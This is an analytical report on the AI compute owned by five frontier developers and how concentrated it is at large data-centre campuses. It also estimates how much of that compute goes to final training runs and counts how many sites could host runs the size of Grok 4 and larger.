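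The estimate for Anthropic relies on a power figure from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e.

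Anthropic's reported spending looks low for a fleet of that size. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent as much as OpenAI, but had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, according to the memo. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips and Google's TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips. OpenAI also had a reason to be careful about its rival's size in a document for investors, though it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the number.

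For SpaceXAI, the researchers count 554,000 H100e at the two Colossus campuses in Memphis and allow about 61,000 more for smaller sites and rented chips, for a total of about 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher total of 635,000, apparently because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second cluster was already running.

### Google and Meta divide their chips in private

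The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are much less certain. Outsiders have a reasonable idea of how many chips the parent companies own, but not of how many each lab gets.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that 3.4 million were running. Google's chief financial officer said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. That half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic, but also chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The researchers guess that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

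DeepMind's share = (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

They acknowledge that this takes "significant guesswork" and that the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. SemiAnalysis estimated that training and research at DeepMind alone used about 40 percent of Google's compute. If that is right, adding the chips that answer consumers' questions would bring DeepMind's total to well over half, leaving little for Google's advertising and search systems.

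Meta also uses many of its AI chips outside its frontier lab, to choose which posts and advertisements people see. These recommendation systems are very profitable, and analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that they used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips. Since then Meta has hired heavily for its frontier lab, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI uses a wide range, 33 to 80 percent, for the lab's share of Meta's running chips.

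### OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining share

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in May 2026 that frontier developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, but that OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger share. The rest goes to smaller language-model developers, companies running freely available models, and systems for uses such as recommendations, images, biology and robotics.

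He bases his argument on growth rates. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's more than quadrupled and Anthropic's grew more than fivefold. By these figures, the two companies' combined share of the world's operational compute rose from about 11 percent at the end of 2024 to 18 percent a year later. The combined share of all five developers rose from roughly 27 to 38 percent.

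In You's hypothetical example, the two leaders have 20 percent of the world's compute, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they couldn't keep growing faster than the total supply of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and You doubts that it could more than double every year unless AI greatly sped up economic growth.

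Evidence since May mostly supports the first part of the argument. In November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Compute should grow faster than spending because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. The two companies can also afford more compute, as their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI (2026).

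If both companies' compute quadrupled in 2026, they would have about 11.7 million H100e at the end of the year, or 29 percent of a world total of around 40 million. This is only a projection, and Epoch AI has not published a formal estimate for that date. One obstacle to such growth is that other customers have already reserved much of the world's compute under long contracts, so the two companies have to buy them out, outbid them for new capacity or wait.

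### How concentrated each developer was

SpaceXAI depended on its largest campuses far more than the other developers did. The table compares each developer's compute at the end of 2025 with one large campus, or two for SpaceXAI. The last column is calculated from both ends of the interval for the developer's total and treats the campus figure as exact.

| Developer | Campus | H100e at the campus | Share of developer's compute | Range |
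|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 1 and 2 | 554,000 | 90% | 79–100% |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 39% | 27–56% |
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | 250,000 | 14% | 11–20% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta Temple | up to 170,000 | up to 17% | up to 28% |
| Google DeepMind | Google New Albany | up to 210,000 | up to 13% | up to 21% |

SpaceXAI's percentage is high partly because the estimate of its total is mostly the sum of the two campuses. But SpaceX has published chip counts for both, and its financial statements are consistent with only a modest amount of rented compute. Even if other sites had 120,000 H100e, which is a generous assumption, Colossus would still have more than 80 percent of the total.

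Anthropic probably relied on two large campuses, New Carlisle and Amazon's Madison site in Mississippi. Madison had about 210,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was likely the only user there, but is less certain of this than it is for New Carlisle. Including Madison brings the share of Anthropic's compute at the two sites to 57 percent.

Abilene may not have been OpenAI's largest site. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta had 370,000 H100e, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft in unknown proportions. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user of another Microsoft site, Project Osmium, with 150,000 H100e, and as one of two users of Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, Arizona, with 210,000 H100e. OpenAI's share of its compute at these four campuses ranged from 23 percent, if it used only Abilene and Osmium, to 56 percent, if it also used all of the two shared sites. The upper figure is about the same share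 as Anthropic had at two campuses.

For Google DeepMind, a campus's total compute is only an upper limit on what DeepMind used there. If Google gave DeepMind the same 46 percent of the chips at every site, New Albany would have held 6 percent of DeepMind's compute instead of 13, but it could also have held none. The 11 Google sites in the June data had about 940,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so DeepMind must have used some chips outside them, even if its total compute was at the low end of the estimated range.

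Meta's share is harder to estimate because its Prometheus campus in Ohio was still adding capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's June data, the campus had 92,000 H100e in October 2025 and 410,000 in mid-January 2026. If Meta's lab used all of it, Prometheus could have supplied between 9 and 41 percent of the median estimate of the lab's compute. The exact share depends on how much was running on 31 December.

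### Why 42 percent is a ceiling

The ten largest campuses had about 2.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, equal to 42 percent of the five developers' 6.13 million. But 42 percent of the developers' compute was at these campuses only if the five together used every chip there, which they almost certainly didn't.

The same limit applies to any other ten campuses on the list. A ranking of sites by how much compute frontier developers used there would leave out chips that serve advertisements or cloud customers, but its top ten still couldn't hold more compute than the ten largest sites do in total.

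| Campus | H100e, end of 2025 | Users |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 470,000 | Anthropic |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | OpenAI and Microsoft, split unknown |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | SpaceXAI |
| Colossus 2 | 280,000 | SpaceXAI |
| Stargate Abilene | 250,000 | OpenAI |
| Amazon Madison | 210,000 | Probably Anthropic |
| Google New Albany | 210,000 | Google, DeepMind's part unknown |
| Microsoft Goodyear | 210,000 | OpenAI and Microsoft, split unknown |
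| Meta Temple | 170,000 | Meta, the frontier lab's part unknown |
| Microsoft Project Osmium | 150,000 | OpenAI |
| **Total** | **2,600,000** | |

Five of the ten campuses (New Carlisle, the two Colossus sites, Abilene and Osmium) each seem to have served a single frontier developer. Together they had 1.43 million H100e, or 23 percent of the five developers' compute. Including Madison raises this to 27 percent. The other four campuses had 960,000 H100e, and if the five developers used half of that, the ten campuses had 35 percent of the developers' compute.

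The ceiling is uncertain because the developers' totals are estimates. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total was probably between about 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, which would put the ceiling between 35 and 50 percent. If Prometheus expanded early and already had 410,000 H100e on 31 December, it would replace Osmium in the top ten and raise the ceiling from 42 to 47 percent.

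The ceiling for December 2026 is harder to estimate because nobody has published the developers' compute for that date. The ten largest campuses had 7.0 to 8.0 million H100e. If the five developers still used 38 percent of the world's 39 million, the ceiling would be 47 to 54 percent. If their share had risen to half, it would be 36 to 41 percent. As the developers take over more of the world's chips, they have to use more medium-sized sites, so the share of their compute at the ten largest campuses can fall even if those campuses don't shrink.

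### Campuses can change users

Colossus 1 shows how quickly these attributions can go out of date. xAI built it in 2024, before SpaceX acquired the company, and apparently used all of it until the spring of 2026. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips (about 280,000 H100e), and part of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the price was $1.25 billion a month.

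When the use of Colossus 1 passed from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, SpaceXAI was left with one large campus and Anthropic had three, including New Carlisle and Madison. The chips stayed where they were, so the campus's share of the world's AI compute did not change. Its share of the five developers' combined compute did not change either, because SpaceXAI and Anthropic are both among the five.

Epoch AI's June data lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 for every date back to 2024, because the user column shows the current tenant. Using that column to calculate concentration at the end of 2025 would attribute to Anthropic 280,000 H100e it didn't yet have, and would reduce SpaceXAI's share at its own campuses from 90 to about 45 percent.

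SpaceX has since also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, and signed a deal with the developer Reflection AI for $150 million a month. Reflection isn't one of the five, so the chips it rents no longer count toward the frontier total. Google's may still count, but outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind or Google's cloud customers will use them. If Google's chips are Nvidia Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, nearly a fifth of what Colossus 2 had in late November.

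The tenants could also leave. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports, from the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, that Anthropic has two agreements with SpaceX worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From January 2027, either side can give 90 days' notice to end the first agreement, and from March it can do the same for the second, so Anthropic could have ended both by the end of May.

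Short rentals are expensive, which limits how often this happens. Google's price works out to about $4.50 per H100e per hour, roughly three times what Epoch AI assumes for long contracts in 2025. Anthropic has been willing to pay a premium. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments between July and September 2026, about half of the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Short-term commitments would have supplied less than half of its chips, because those chips cost more.

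Even where a campus's tenant is known, it may be unclear what the tenant uses the chips for. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI probably excludes the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers, and OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from that service since April 2026. If Microsoft runs the service at Fairwater Atlanta, the chips there may be running an OpenAI model without being part of OpenAI's compute.

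### How much of the compute goes to training?

The most detailed evidence is about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from journalists' descriptions of documents that investors had seen, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so the $1 billion would be one year's share of $2 billion of research compute bought in 2024. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D) compute.

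They then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between early 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of it. They assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. For GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and others, they estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. The final runs together came to about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of R&D compute. The other 90 percent went to experiments, artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

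The investor documents date from September 2024, so the spending for the last part of the year was a forecast. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years rather than the two assumed here, it bought $3 billion of research compute that year, and the final runs' share drops to 8 percent.

Denain and Wu later repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers that had published their spending before selling shares. Final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model called Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12 percent. MiniMax and Z.ai spent only $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute, so little can be inferred from them about the size of frontier runs, but their figures show that OpenAI's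 share wasn't unusual.

Chips are busier during a final run than during experiments, which involve more failed jobs and waiting. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations performed than these percentages indicate. But spending is a better guide to which chips are occupied, and where, because a developer pays for a rented chip whether it is busy or idle.

The evidence for 2025 is thinner. According to Epoch AI, R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell to about half that year. Anthropic's share was higher, with $4.1 billion of its $6.8 billion in compute spending going to model training, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. Final training runs may have become a smaller share of OpenAI's R&D compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about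 $5 billion to $9 billion.

### Why a training share can't be calculated

About half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 went to R&D. If final training runs took the same 9.6 percent of that as in 2024, they used about 84,000 H100e, averaged over time. A developer might use several times as many chips for a few months and then none. If the other four developers divided their compute in the same way, final runs at all five used about 290,000 H100e on average, less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute.

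New Carlisle alone had 470,000, more than enough for all of this work, so the limit that works for total compute is useless here.

The upper limit is slightly more useful if "training" includes experiments. If R&D is taken as half of the five developers' compute, it used about 3.1 million H100e. The ten largest campuses had 2.6 million, so those campuses could have held at most 85 percent of R&D compute. There is still no lower limit, because a developer could have used the large campuses for inference and run its experiments elsewhere.

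Final training runs seem to be far more concentrated than compute in general, judging by GPT-4.5. Epoch AI based its estimate of the run's size on the Goodyear campus, which had about 58,000 H100e in January 2025, or 15 percent of what OpenAI was using at the time. The run cost roughly $390 million, about four-fifths of the $480 million OpenAI spent on final training. If it took place entirely at Goodyear, that campus did most of the company's final training for the year. However, the cost range for GPT-4.5 is very wide, and this is one model from one company.

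### A run the size of Grok 4

A count of suitable sites avoids the question of what each campus was doing. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may well have used more, since most developers no longer disclose it. The number of chips needed for a run is:

H100e needed = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

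At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, for a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) = 73,000 H100e

The chips are half as fast in 16-bit format, so the same run would need 146,000 H100e. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100e from February 2025, enough for the run in either format.

The next table shows how many sites had enough compute on 30 June 2026 for runs of this size and larger. The counts are based on Epoch AI's June data, which gives 33 sites for the smallest requirement, with the later corrections to Zhangbei, Pryor, Lake Mariner, Prometheus, New Carlisle and Colossus 2. They also include the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia.

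| Operations in the run | H100e needed, 8-bit | Sites | H100e needed, 16-bit | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 73,000 | about 31 | 146,000 | 21 |
| 10²⁷ | 146,000 | 21 | 292,000 | 6 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 292,000 | 6 | 585,000 | 3 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 731,000 | 2 | 1,460,000 | 0 |
| 10²⁸ | 1,460,000 | 0 | 2,920,000 | 0 |

Three of the 21 sites (Denton and Helios in Texas, and Rosemount in Minnesota) were projected to pass the threshold in the last two weeks of June, so the true number could have been 18. The six sites in the middle of the table were Colossus 2, Fairwater Atlanta, New Carlisle, Abilene, Fairwater Wisconsin and Prometheus. They belong to five companies, none of which is Google. Google's largest listed site at the time, Columbus, had 220,000 H100e, so Google would have had to link several campuses or use an unlisted one for a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

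Sites have grown quickly since then. In late November, five campuses each had the 731,000 H100e needed for a run ten times the size of Grok 4. Colossus 2 had just enough compute for a run of 10²⁸ operations, but only if SpaceX took back every chip it had rented out.

xAI was reportedly getting only 11 percent utilization from its chips in 2026. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4 would need 266,000 H100e for 100 days, and the number of suitable sites would fall from 31 to 8. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilization than in the main phase of training for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. A developer that spends much of a run on reinforcement learning would therefore need more chips than the table shows, or more time. Doubling the run to 200 days would halve the number of chips needed.

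### What a count can answer

Counting the sites that could have hosted a run the size of Grok 4 takes much less information than estimating a share of compute. The count doesn't depend on the world total or the deployment lag, which are the largest sources of error in the top-ten share, or on how a developer divides its compute between training and inference. Errors at individual sites also have a limited effect. If Epoch had overestimated every site by 30 percent, the count would be 26 instead of 31.

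It is also closer to what an inspector or a government would want to know. To detect a large training run, they need to know how many sites could host one, which a share of last year's training doesn't show. In mid-2026, watching the ten largest campuses would have missed about two-thirds of the sites suitable for a run the size of Grok 4. For a run four times as large, in 8-bit format, the ten largest would have included every suitable site on the list.

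The count is too high if the chips at a site aren't all on one fast network, or if the owner has promised them to customers. It is too low if the list is missing sites. Missing sites affect the count more for smaller runs, because the list is far more likely to be missing a site with 73,000 H100e than one with 731,000. The count also doesn't show who could use a site. Colossus 2 could host a very large run, but SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Google would each have only part of the site.

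The number of sites that can host the largest runs may also fall over time, even as more sites are built. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year. Extending the training trend from Grok 4 gives a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in mid-2026, which would need 366,000 H100e in 8-bit format. Six listed sites had that much. A year later, the trend reaches 1.25 × 10²⁸ operations and 1.83 million H100e, slightly more than the 1.82 million planned for Colossus 2, which Epoch expects to be the largest site then.

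Developers may not follow the trend that far. GPT-5 shows that a company can release a better model with a smaller final run. A developer that wants a run of that size in 2027 could train for longer, raise its utilization or split the work between linked campuses. If it split the work, it would no longer need a single campus large enough for the whole run, so the number of such campuses would not limit who could do one.
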